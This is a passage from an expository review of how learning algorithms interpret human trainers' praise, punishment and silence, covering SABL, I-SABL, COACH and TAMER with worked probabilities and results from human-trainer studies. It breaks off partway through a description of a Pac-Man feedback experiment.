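### Learning algorithms as hypotheses about the trainer

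Cederborg and Oudeyer describe every algorithm that learns from a person as an *interpretation hypothesis*, a guess about how the person's behaviour relates to what she wants. For example, an algorithm that imitates demonstrations assumes that demonstrated actions are usually better than random ones. They propose that designers state these guesses openly, so that a learner can hold several at once and drop or adjust those that predict the trainer's behaviour poorly.

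Suppose a trainer gives a robot feedback with a plus button and a minus button. She might be comparing its latest action with the best possible one, or with its previous seven. The robot can test this by repeating one mediocre action eight times. On the eighth, she should still press minus if she is comparing it with the best possible action, but she has no reason to press either button if she is comparing it with the previous seven, which were the same.

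The robot can also use a task it already knows to work out what the trainer's button presses mean. If it has learned from demonstrations how to stack cups, it can check the button presses from that period against what it now knows to be right. It might find that the trainer often pressed plus after a failed attempt. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite a study in which people did this to encourage the robot, and did it less when they had a separate button for encouragement. If the robot can't tell encouragement from praise, it may do best to ignore this trainer's buttons and learn from something else.

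*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) applies a similar idea to facial expressions. People watched a program perform a task that determined their pay. Because the researchers knew the reward at each moment, they could train a model to connect expressions with rewards, then use it to learn a task from people's faces.

Lazzati and Metelli define feedback as data together with a statement of how the data relate to the trainer's aim. If that statement is false, the learner can draw the wrong conclusion even with unlimited data.

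Cederborg and Oudeyer also redefine a successful action as one the trainer would approve of if she knew everything she considers relevant. She may be delighted with her clean flat, but would be less pleased if she knew the noise had disturbed the neighbours. The learner can't observe this informed opinion, so it has no certain measure of how well it is doing.

### A model of when trainers stay silent

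Loftin and colleagues formalize this idea for trainers who can praise, punish or say nothing. In their model, the trainer judges whether an action fits the target policy, and she misjudges it with probability *e*. If she thinks the action is correct, she stays silent with probability *m*⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it is incorrect, she stays silent with probability *m*⁻ and otherwise punishes it.

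| Response | Probability if the action is right | Probability if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*⁺) | *e*(1 − *m*⁺) |
| Punishment | *e*(1 − *m*⁻) | (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − *e*)*m*⁺ + *e* *m*⁻ | *e* *m*⁺ + (1 − *e*)*m*⁻ |

The two *m* values describe the training strategy. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, both are 0.1 for a balanced trainer. A reward-focused trainer has an *m*⁺ of 0.1 and an *m*⁻ of 0.9, and a punishment-focused trainer has the reverse.

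Explicit signals mean the same thing whatever the trainer's strategy. Praise is (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, because the factor 1 − *m*⁺ cancels out of the ratio. If *e* is 0.05, praise multiplies the odds that the action is right by 19, and punishment divides them by 19. Learners that assume different strategies therefore interpret only the trainer's silences differently.

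Suppose a learner has four equally likely actions, tries one and gets no response. If it assumes that the trainer is punishment-focused and *e* is 0.05, the chance of silence is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 after a right action and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 after a wrong one. The probability that the action is right becomes

(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.67.

The same silence leads to very different conclusions under other assumptions.

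| Assumed strategy | Chance of silence if right | Chance of silence if wrong | Probability of being right after one silence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment-focused | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward-focused | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Two silences from a punishment-focused trainer raise the probability more than a single word of praise, which would have raised it to 0.86. If she punished everything that looked wrong to her and never praised anything, one silence would raise it exactly as much as praise.

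The difference between the two *m* values matters more than the label. A trainer with an *m*⁺ of 0.1 and an *m*⁻ of 0.4 counts as balanced, but one silence from her lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.09.

*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) finds the same pattern in a setting without training. A platform knows whether a peer agrees with a forecaster and decides when to tell her. If the platform always reveals agreement, she can infer disagreement from silence, but she learns nothing from it if the platform conceals agreement and disagreement equally often.

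A learner can draw conclusions even from what an explicit remark leaves out. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a learner that takes instructions in ordinary language. If the teacher says "pink circles", the learner concludes that pink circles are good. It also lowers the importance of every feature she didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers talk about what matters.

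### Learning when the strategy is known

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. The simpler one, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), needs the values of *e*, *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ in advance.

For the cartoon dog, SABL keeps four probabilities for each rat position, one for each side of the screen, and starts them all at 25%. When a rat appears, the dog runs to the side with the highest probability. The trainer then responds or stays silent. SABL multiplies each side's probability by the chance that the trainer would have reacted that way if that side were the right one, then rescales the four so they add up to 100%. If the trainer gives several signals after one action, SABL uses only the last, so she can correct a slip by pressing the other button.

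If SABL mistakes a reward-focused trainer for a punishment-focused one, her occasional punishments won't correct the error, because her silences outnumber them by about nine to one and each punishment offsets fewer than two silences.

A designer who doesn't know the strategy can set *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ to the same value. SABL then ignores silence.

### Learning the strategy as well

The other algorithm, Inferring SABL (I-SABL), treats the trainer's strategy as another unknown to infer. If explicit feedback has already shown which actions are right in some situations, the learner can compare how often the trainer stayed silent there after right actions and after wrong ones. It can then use that comparison to interpret her silences in other situations.

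This method goes a long way towards settling the case of the trainer who said "no" to A and C and nothing after B, while the learner never tried D. Suppose she could also have given praise, *e* is 0.05, and the learner starts out thinking that the balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused strategies are equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities for each combination of right action and strategy gives these results:

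| Learner | B is right | D is right | A or C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores silence | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Infers the strategy | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Knows she is punishment-focused | 85% | 14% | 1% |

The learner that infers the strategy now assigns an 82% probability to the trainer being punishment-focused, mainly because a reward-focused trainer would rarely have said "no" twice. This also helps in new situations. If the learner faces another situation with four options and the trainer is silent after its first action, the probability that this action is right rises from 25% to 63%. It would rise to 67% for a learner that knew her strategy from the start.

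Checking every combination is impractical for the dog, which has far too many possible policies. I-SABL instead uses *expectation maximisation*, a standard method for estimating one unknown when another is also hidden. It starts with a random guess at the policy and weighs every possible pair of *m* values by how well the pair would explain the whole record if that guess were right. Using these weights, it then chooses the action in each situation with the highest value of

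α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences,

where the counts are for that action in that situation. This gives a better guess at the policy, and I-SABL repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

The sign of β shows how the algorithm treats silence. It is positive if the record suggests that the trainer mostly punishes, negative if it suggests that she mostly praises, and close to zero if her silences appear unrelated to whether the action was right. With the values used above, a silence from a trainer known to focus on punishment counts as about 0.6 of a praise.

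More recent methods use the same structure. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) describes a learner that searches for a target using scores, comparisons or pass/fail verdicts, without knowing which relevance criterion they reflect. The learner keeps a probability for each pair of target and criterion. Summing these over the criteria gives the most likely target, and summing over the targets gives the criterion that best explains the feedback.

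### Results with human trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online with people who trained the cartoon dog. A rat appeared every two seconds, and the learner had no information about how the twelve positions related to each other. Participants stopped when they thought the dog had learned the task or would not improve.

One study compared SABL with the two simple reward-based learners. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that treated it as zero reward.

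This is good evidence for treating feedback as a message, but it doesn't show whether interpreting silence helps, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence too. SABL may have done better partly because of how it handled repeated signals. The reward-based learners added up all the signals after an action, so a trainer who pressed the wrong button three times had to outweigh all three. One participant reported giving up to five rewards for a single success.

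The other study did test the value of silence, by comparing I-SABL with a version of SABL that ignored silence. Most participants had some dog-training experience, and 26 of the 43 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two didn't differ significantly in how quickly they learned half or three quarters of the policy, but I-SABL took significantly fewer steps to learn all of it. That fits how I-SABL works, because it can't learn much from silence until it has learned some correct actions from explicit feedback.

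SABL did much worse here than its earlier 53%. Loftin and colleagues think this is because people with dog-training experience were more likely to praise successes and ignore mistakes, which left SABL with fewer usable signals. They didn't include the reward-based learners this time, so we can't tell how much worse those would have done. Punishment-focused trainers were very rare in both studies, so the result mainly supports reading silence as "wrong" when a trainer usually praises. The evidence for reading it as "right" comes from simulations.

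### Results with simulated trainers

Loftin and colleagues ran the simulations on a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible destinations and two types of obstacle. The learner had to work out where the trainer wanted it to go and which types of obstacle, if any, to avoid, which gave 192 possible tasks. An action was right for a task if it was part of a best route, so one response could count for or against many tasks at once. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner ranked the right policy as most likely.

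| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the strategy | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Assumes balanced, so ignores silence | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes reward-focused | 67 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Assumes punishment-focused | 66 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

With the punishment-focused trainer, learning took almost four times as long when the learner ignored silence as when it interpreted silence correctly. Inferring the trainer's strategy avoided most of this slowdown. The remaining gap, between 51 and 76 steps, may be partly chance, because the margins of error were about 18 and 25 steps. Learners that assumed the opposite strategy did far worse than those that ignored silence.

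The punishment-focused trainer also had to give very few explicit signals. A learner that knew her strategy needed only 11 on average to find the right policy, one that inferred it needed 15, and one that ignored silence needed 37. With the reward-focused trainer, even a learner that knew the strategy needed 51. As a learner improves, a punishment-focused trainer has fewer mistakes to punish, and the learner can keep learning from her silence.

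These results are close to a best case, because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model the learner used and the learner knew their error rate. Loftin and colleagues estimated that the people who trained the dog had an average error rate of 8.5% in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in a later study with paid online workers. These estimates come only from explicit signals, because nobody can tell whether a silent trainer misjudged an action.

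The difference between those rates matters to a learner because praise multiplies the odds that an action is right by about 28 if the error rate is 3.4%, but only by about 11 if it is 8.5%. The model also treats errors as independent, so SABL will become overconfident if the trainer keeps making the same mistake.

### When two interpretations fit equally well

A learner that infers the trainer's strategy needs an initial assumption about it. Suppose a dog can only sit or lie down, and its trainer says nothing each time it sits. She might be punishing only mistakes and want it to sit, or praising only successes and want it to lie down. Both explanations fit the silence equally well, however many times the dog sits.

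One explicit signal can show which explanation is more likely. If the dog lies down and a punishment-focused trainer wants it to sit, she says "no" 85.5% of the time. If a reward-focused trainer wants it to lie down, she says "no" only when she misjudges the correct action and then punishes it, which happens 0.5% of the time. A "no" therefore favours the first explanation, in which she wants the dog to sit, by 171 to 1.

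With more than two actions, a learner can infer something about what silence means from silence alone. Suppose it tries two of four actions in the same situation and gets silence after both. Only one action can be right, so silence can't have meant "right" both times. If the learner again starts with the three strategies equally likely, it now gives each untried action a 38% probability of being right and each tried one 12%. This inference would fail if the trainer thought both actions were fine.

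Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that praise usually means "right" and punishment usually means "wrong". Without that assumption, the learner has to work out what every signal means. The 2014 survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* describes algorithms by Lopes, Grizou and others for trainers who use words the learner doesn't know. A word might mean "correct" or "incorrect", or name an action, and the trainer might also say nothing. The learner estimates the task, the type of feedback and the meanings of the words at the same time.

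*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) applies the idea to signals such as brain recordings, which aren't labelled by whether the person is pleased. A learner may be able to sort these signals into two groups without knowing which group means "good". If it assumes that random actions usually turn out badly, it can infer that the signals that mostly follow random actions are probably the bad ones. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) studies a harder case, in which the signal also depends on the action. It uses reference policies to resolve the ambiguity, but the learner has to know in advance whether each policy does unusually well or unusually badly.

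Having several trainers can help if most of them are reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner whose trainers compare pairs of behaviours, some of whom consistently pick the worse one. The learner estimates the value of each behaviour and a level of trust for each trainer. If the trust is negative, it reverses that trainer's choices, so even a hostile trainer becomes useful. But reversing all the values and trust levels together fits the choices equally well.

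Hosseini and colleagues start the learner with equal trust in every trainer and no opinion about the behaviours, so the majority of trainers decides which version it adopts. The learner found the correct version in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable trainers and one hostile one, but in none with one reliable trainer and three hostile ones. When the learner instead began with strong random opinions, it was right only 36% of the time, even with three reliable trainers out of four.

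### Degrees of quality and reasons for staying silent

Loftin and colleagues' model treats an action as either correct or incorrect. A model by He and colleagues adds degrees of correctness by making both praise and punishment depend on how far an action is from the one the trainer prefers. Their algorithm alternates between estimating her preferred actions and estimating how quickly her tolerance falls as actions get further from them.

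He and colleagues compared their algorithm with I-SABL by having 40 people adjust a lamp with ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. Their algorithm needed an average of 6.0 steps to find the preferred level for each activity, and I-SABL needed 8.2. People who set the lamp themselves took 7.9 because they had to compare similar levels to find out what they liked. The algorithm also did better in a version of the dog task with another 40 people.

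Brightness suits this model well because a level next to the ideal one is usually almost as good. The lamp study also provides little evidence about real silence, because participants pressed a button marked "No Feedback" when they had no opinion. In simulations, the algorithm still beat I-SABL when trainers' response rates were random, as long as the best action got the most praise and the least punishment.

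Other models account for why someone might not react. *MILE* (2025) models when a person will take over from a robot, including the effort it takes her to intervene. If taking over is difficult, she will do it only when the robot's action looks much worse than her own, so her silence rules out disasters but not mediocre actions. If it is easy, her silence is stronger evidence that the robot is doing well. She also has to act on a prediction, because it is too late to step in once the robot has knocked a glass jar off the counter.

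*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats leaving a robot's off switch alone as a choice. The better it would be for the robot to continue, the more likely the person is to leave it running. With one setting of the formula, the person does so 73% of the time if continuing is worth 1 point more than stopping, and 27% of the time if it is worth 1 point less. Leaving the switch alone is then modest evidence that the robot should continue.

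A supervisor may also put up with a single mistake but not a series of them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model the chance that she stops the learner at a given step as

1 − e^(−λ*L*),

where *L* is the total loss from its actions so far and λ is how unforgiving she is. (Older mistakes can count for less.) Suppose λ is 0.1, the learner loses 1 point at every step, and she forgets nothing. She lets it past the first step 90% of the time, but past the first ten only 0.4% of the time. A long silence is therefore strong evidence that the learner is doing well, even though a short one says little.

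Baur and colleagues tested this in simulations, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best possible. They also tried giving the learner a wrong idea of how readily the supervisor stops it. The table shows the results for two grid tasks.

| Feedback | Task | Right idea of the supervisor | Wrong idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only | Cliff | 84 | 29 |
| Stops only | Sparse rewards | 90 | 20 |
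| Stops, demonstrations, comparisons and ratings | Cliff | 100 | 100 |
| Stops, demonstrations, comparisons and ratings | Sparse rewards | 100 | 90 |

A learner with only one kind of feedback relied heavily on interpreting it correctly, while a learner with several kinds could largely make up for a mistake about stops. This supports Cederborg and Oudeyer's advice to learn from several sources together. But when the learner misjudged how reliable the demonstrations were, its scores fell to 38 and 50 even with all four kinds of feedback.

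Real interventions also seem to depend on what happened earlier. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that when people could take over from a robot, its latest action fell short of the best available one by nearly the same amount whether or not they intervened. Takeovers tended to come after progress had stalled or reversed. Loftin and colleagues' model would attribute a takeover to the latest action, although the person may have been reacting to the last several.

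Their model also assumes that a trainer keeps the same strategy throughout a session and, as Peng and colleagues note, in every situation. Most participants did, but some didn't. One rewarded every success at first and ignored mistakes, then rewarded successes only at random once the dog had improved. At the start, this trainer's silence suggested a mistake, but later it often followed a correct action.

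A learner that kept the original interpretation would gradually lose confidence in what it had learned. Suppose it is 99% sure of an action and still assumes that the trainer is reward-focused, with the values used above. One silence lowers its confidence to 94%, a second to 72% and a third to 30%, so it would abandon a correct action after three silences in a row.

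## Reading feedback as a judgement of the learner's current behaviour

A trainer may stop giving praise without having changed her strategy. A piano teacher might praise a beginner for playing a piece slowly with all the right notes, but stop an advanced pupil who plays it the same way. Loftin and colleagues' model can't represent this, because its trainer considers only whether an action fits the target policy. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people also compare an action with what the learner usually does. The same action can then earn praise early in training and silence or blame later.

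### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, where zero meant "Do Nothing". Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, and praise and treats on the other.

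Each participant watched three preprogrammed walks, so their feedback did not change what the dogs did. Every dog was "alright" on the third walk, but the first two walks differed between groups. The table shows how people responded to the first step of the third walk, which was the same in all three groups.

| Group | First two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
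| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

The improving dog got significantly better feedback than either of the others (p < 0.01 for both comparisons), so the dog's history affected people's judgements. The evidence that they actually praised the improving dog is weaker, because a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

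The steady dog got the lowest average feedback of the three, although the difference from the degrading dog wasn't significant. This is harder to explain, because if people judged a step only against the dog's usual behaviour, a dog that did what it always did should have got about zero. Perhaps people were annoyed that it had ignored their corrections on the first two walks, or perhaps they also compared the detour with the route they wanted.

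### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected total if the learner behaves as usual from *s* onward, so V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the learner's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one in *s*. "Reward" here stands for what the trainer wants, and the learner never sees it. The trainer can't see the learner's policy, so she has to estimate it by watching the learner.

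Suppose a driver behind a tractor can either stay there, which is worth 6 points, or overtake. Overtaking is worth 0 to a poor driver, who botches the rest of the manoeuvre, and 10 to a good one. If each driver overtakes half the time, V is 3 for the poor driver and 8 for the good one. Staying behind therefore has an advantage of +3 for the poor driver, who is praised for it, and −2 for the good driver, who is blamed for it.

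The sign changes here because overtaking is worth more to a better driver. If each action has the same value for every learner, the sign can change only when there are at least three actions, because the better of two is never worse than their average. For example, suppose the dog's short route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the walk through the green 0.

| Dog's usual behaviour | V | Advantage of short route | Advantage of detour | Advantage of crossing the green |
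|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 80%, others 10% each | 1.6 | +8.4 | +4.4 | −1.6 |
| Always the detour | 6.0 | +4.0 | 0 | −6.0 |
| Short route 80%, others 10% each | 8.6 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −8.6 |
| Always the short route | 10.0 | 0 | −4.0 | −10.0 |

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place. After each action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

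Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where *f* is the feedback, α is a step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the action and ∇π(s, a) is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the learner gets fewer chances to update on rare actions.

Suppose the dog uses a softmax policy with a step size of 0.1, and the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. If the dog that mostly crosses the green takes the detour, the feedback of +4.4 raises the detour's probability from 10% to about 18%. If the dog that mostly takes the short route takes the detour, the feedback of −2.6 lowers that probability from 10% to about 7%.

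If the feedback equals Q, these updates move the policy, on average, in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Subtracting V from the feedback doesn't change this average direction. V is the same for every action in a situation, and a push that favours all actions equally cancels out because their probabilities must add up to one. Either kind of feedback therefore leads COACH to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

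The advantage also helps when feedback arrives late. COACH can apply feedback on one action to earlier actions too. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH that does this still converges with advantage feedback. The proof relies on the advantage averaging zero over the learner's own choices, so feedback on later actions adds noise to the update for an earlier one but doesn't bias it.

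### Why only punishment is left at the end

In the last row of the table, no action has a positive advantage. The short route scores zero because the dog always takes it, and the other two score below zero. A trainer who gives feedback this way therefore ends up punishing mistakes and staying silent about correct actions, even if she mostly praised at the start. In Loftin and colleagues' terms, she has become punishment-focused, though she has followed the same rule throughout.

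For this dog, zero feedback means that the action is optimal. But zero can also mean that nobody judged the action, because the trainer was distracted or had left. Even when she did judge it, zero strictly means only that the action was no better or worse than usual. The dog that always takes the detour therefore also gets zero, although a better route exists.

A learner can find out more by doing something unusual. If the dog that always takes the detour tries the short route, an attentive trainer will praise it. If the dog that always takes the short route crosses the green, she will punish it. If she doesn't react, she has probably stopped judging.

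COACH leaves the policy unchanged after every zero, so it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of zero. This prevents the forgetting that occurs when a learner averages zeros into its record of past praise. But COACH also learns nothing from silence, even when a strategy-aware learner would infer from the trainer's silence that an action was right.

### What goes wrong when a learner assumes fixed meanings

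TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted signal, so it can abandon a correct action if the trainer's praise for it shrinks. In the table, the short route earns +8.4 while the dog is bad at the task and +1.4 once the dog usually takes it. When the prediction for the short route falls below the 4.4 that the dog remembers for the detour, the dog goes back to the detour, even though the trainer has praised the short route every time.

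MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect in a real robot. They trained it with TAMER, first giving it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then teaching it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward. The reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still. In COACH, any praise strengthens the action.

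The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only three with TAMER. The test favoured COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved.

A simulation on a small grid gives a more balanced comparison. When feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When feedback marked each action that matched an optimal policy, whatever the learner usually did, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

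SABL, which combines evidence about the target policy by multiplication, has a different problem. Suppose it starts with four equally likely actions and assumes a 5% error rate. If the trainer praises a mediocre action three times, SABL assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to that action being the one she wants. If she later raises her standards, it takes three "no"s to bring the probability back to 25%. SABL has to treat some of these six signals as errors, even though she meant all of them.

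Old feedback can also mislead a learner that stores it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and used it to teach tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. This version reuses past feedback, which is always +1 or −1. If a trainer praised both the detour and the short route when the dog was still bad at the task, both are stored as +1. Replaying that feedback can't show the dog, once it has improved, that the detour is now a mistake.

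### Satisfied trainers and tired ones

Trainers often give less feedback as training goes on. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people training a TAMER learner gave much less feedback later in training than at first. We would expect this if they judged the learner by its current behaviour, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could also explain the decline. Their experiment therefore looked at whether feedback was positive or negative, because fatigue can't explain why people praise a step after one history and punish the same step after another.

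One way to separate the two explanations is to make a good learner worse. A satisfied trainer should start responding again, mostly with punishment, while a tired one should stay quiet. Another way is to give a fresh trainer a learner that is already good. If fatigue causes the decline in feedback, she should praise the learner often at first, but if people judge improvement, she should say little from the start.

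Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) ran something close to the first test in *How humans teach agents*. Students trained TAMER to play Tetris, and in one group the learner chose worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. Overall, these trainers didn't give significantly more feedback than those whose learner always chose the move it rated highest. Because a learner that still plays badly can't visibly get worse, the researchers separately compared the people who had trained it well. Among them, those whose learner sometimes chose worse moves gave more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), with 10 people in one group and 16 in the other.

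This is weak evidence against fatigue as the whole explanation. It also suggests that provoking a trainer harms the learner's performance, because across all participants the learners that misbehaved ended up playing Tetris worse.

### Later tests

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran the largest test, with 900 online workers. Participants rated videos of programs playing Atari games from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Excellent"). In all three games, people who had just watched a bad player rated a mediocre one higher than people who saw the mediocre player first, and people who had just watched a good player rated it lower. This supports the claim that feedback is relative. The effect was clear in both directions, unlike in the dog experiment.

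But these people were only rating videos, so the effect can't depend on an intention to guide a learner. Ramesh and colleagues attribute it to a *contrast effect*, a bias in which something looks worse after something better. They cite a study that found the same bias in investors, who are less impressed by today's earnings news if yesterday's was surprisingly good. If this explanation is right, some of what MacGlashan and colleagues treat as useful guidance is a distortion that a designer should correct. Showing trainers a different learner first could help distinguish guidance from bias. A trainer has no reason to hold one learner to another's standard, but a contrast effect would still change her ratings.

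Ramesh and colleagues also simulated a trainer whose rewards shrank as the learner set new records. In the game Breakout, the average score fell from 24.2 to as little as 0.3. But some gradual reductions more than doubled the score in Beam Rider. The learner treated the signals as ordinary reward, so these results don't show how COACH would have performed.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that people gave very different live feedback to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. This is weaker evidence, because a change in what they expected of the learner could explain the difference, but so could inattention or inconsistency.

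Other results suggest that the advantage is only part of what people express. The advantage averages zero over the learner's choices, so a trainer who followed it exactly would give equal amounts of praise and punishment in total. Knox and colleagues instead found more praise than punishment in every group. A trainer who is slow to notice how much the learner has improved would give some excess praise, because she would compare its actions with a standard that is too low.

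That explanation works less well for an experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). Forty-one people trained a virtual dog that improved over several simulated days, whatever feedback it got, and then performed perfectly for seven. On a scale from −1 to 1, praise for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day. After the seven perfect days it was still about 0.43, although the advantage would have been zero by then. The trainers' ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability very closely, so they had noticed the improvement. They seem to have kept praising correct steps because the steps were correct.

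Despite these results, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, describes human feedback as better represented by an advantage than by a reward, citing the 2017 dog experiment.

Human learners also take the trainer's expectations into account. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people welcomed praise from a teacher who didn't know their ability. When they believed the teacher knew their ability, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one.

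## What people mean when they give no feedback

The effect of a trainer's silence depends on whether the learner counts it as zero, as evidence about what the trainer wants, or as a sign that the learner's action was no better than usual. No single interpretation suits every trainer, so a designer needs to know how people use silence. Researchers have studied this mostly by watching trainers, but the best evidence about human learners comes from experiments in the 1950s and 1960s.

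### When trainers say nothing

Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions from two groups of people by strategy. The volunteers all trained a cartoon dog, while the paid online workers taught the same task to a learner that looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
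| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Among both paid workers and volunteers, the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions in at least 96% of sessions. Most paid workers also punished mistakes, while most volunteers gave no feedback on them.

These figures may understate how many people rarely respond. The volunteers' sessions count only if the trainer declared the training finished, and the paid workers' sessions only if the learner got at least half of the policy right. A trainer who hardly reacted would have struggled to meet either condition.

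The volunteers weren't typical of the public either. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of them from a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The second study showed this less clearly, but only four of its participants had no experience, too few for a good comparison. Dog trainers have a practical reason to withhold punishment because it has more unintended side effects on dogs than reward does.

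The paid workers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. People used much the same strategies whether the learner looked like a robot or a dog. When the dog yelped after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% when it didn't, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

A learner can infer something from silence even if it knows only which group its trainer came from. Suppose it tries one of four equally likely actions and gets no response. Suppose also that trainers misjudge 5% of actions, and that each strategy has the 10% and 90% chances of silence that Loftin and colleagues used in their simulations. The probability that the action is right falls from 25% to 9% if the trainer is a volunteer, but only to 17% if she is a paid worker. Silence makes the action less likely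 to be right in both cases because so few people in either group kept quiet about successes.

### Whether trainers change strategy

Most trainers kept the same strategy throughout a session. Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified the strategy in each half separately. The two halves matched in 84.7% of sessions in the first study and about 92% in the second.

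The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced training, in 10 of the 144 sessions in the first study. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, these trainers began to punish its remaining mistakes to protect what the dog had learned.

Only 4 of the 227 volunteer sessions switched to a punishment-focused strategy. Many more should have done so if people judged each action only against the learner's current behaviour. This is evidence that the advantage doesn't fully explain how people trained this dog, but the test is fairly weak. Volunteers stopped when they thought the dog had learned the task, so they spent little time training a dog that was already good. A trainer whose praise fell from 95% to 60% of correct actions would also have stayed in the same category.

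### The Pac-Man study

Cederborg and colleagues found that a learner did better when it counted silence as approval, which seems to contradict the dog studies. They asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of a simple version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets and avoids a ghost. One key meant "correct action" and another meant "bad action". The game paused after every move to give them time to respond, but about 30% of the time they still gave no feedback.

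At first nobody told them what silence would mean. After they had judged two recordings, the researchers gave 13 of them one rule and the other 13 another:

| What the learner would take silence to mean | Press "correct" | Stay silent | Press "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made no mistake | Only if sure the move was best | If the move was reasonably good | Whenever it could have done better |
| It could have done better | If the move was reasonably good | If the move was not very good | Only if sure of a serious mistake |

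Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two recordings. The mirroring was meant to keep people from recognising the games while letting the researchers compare judgements of identical moves.

The judgements went to a learner that also learned from the game's own points. For each move, it took the number of "correct" verdicts minus the number of "bad" ones, *d*, and calculated the probability that the move was good as

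0.7^*d* / (0.7^*d* + 0.3^*d*).

A move with no verdicts had a 50% probability of being correct. One "correct" verdict raised that to 70%, and two raised it to 84%. The learner multiplied this probability by the one it estimated from its own experience, so the verdicts influenced its choices but did not fully determine them.

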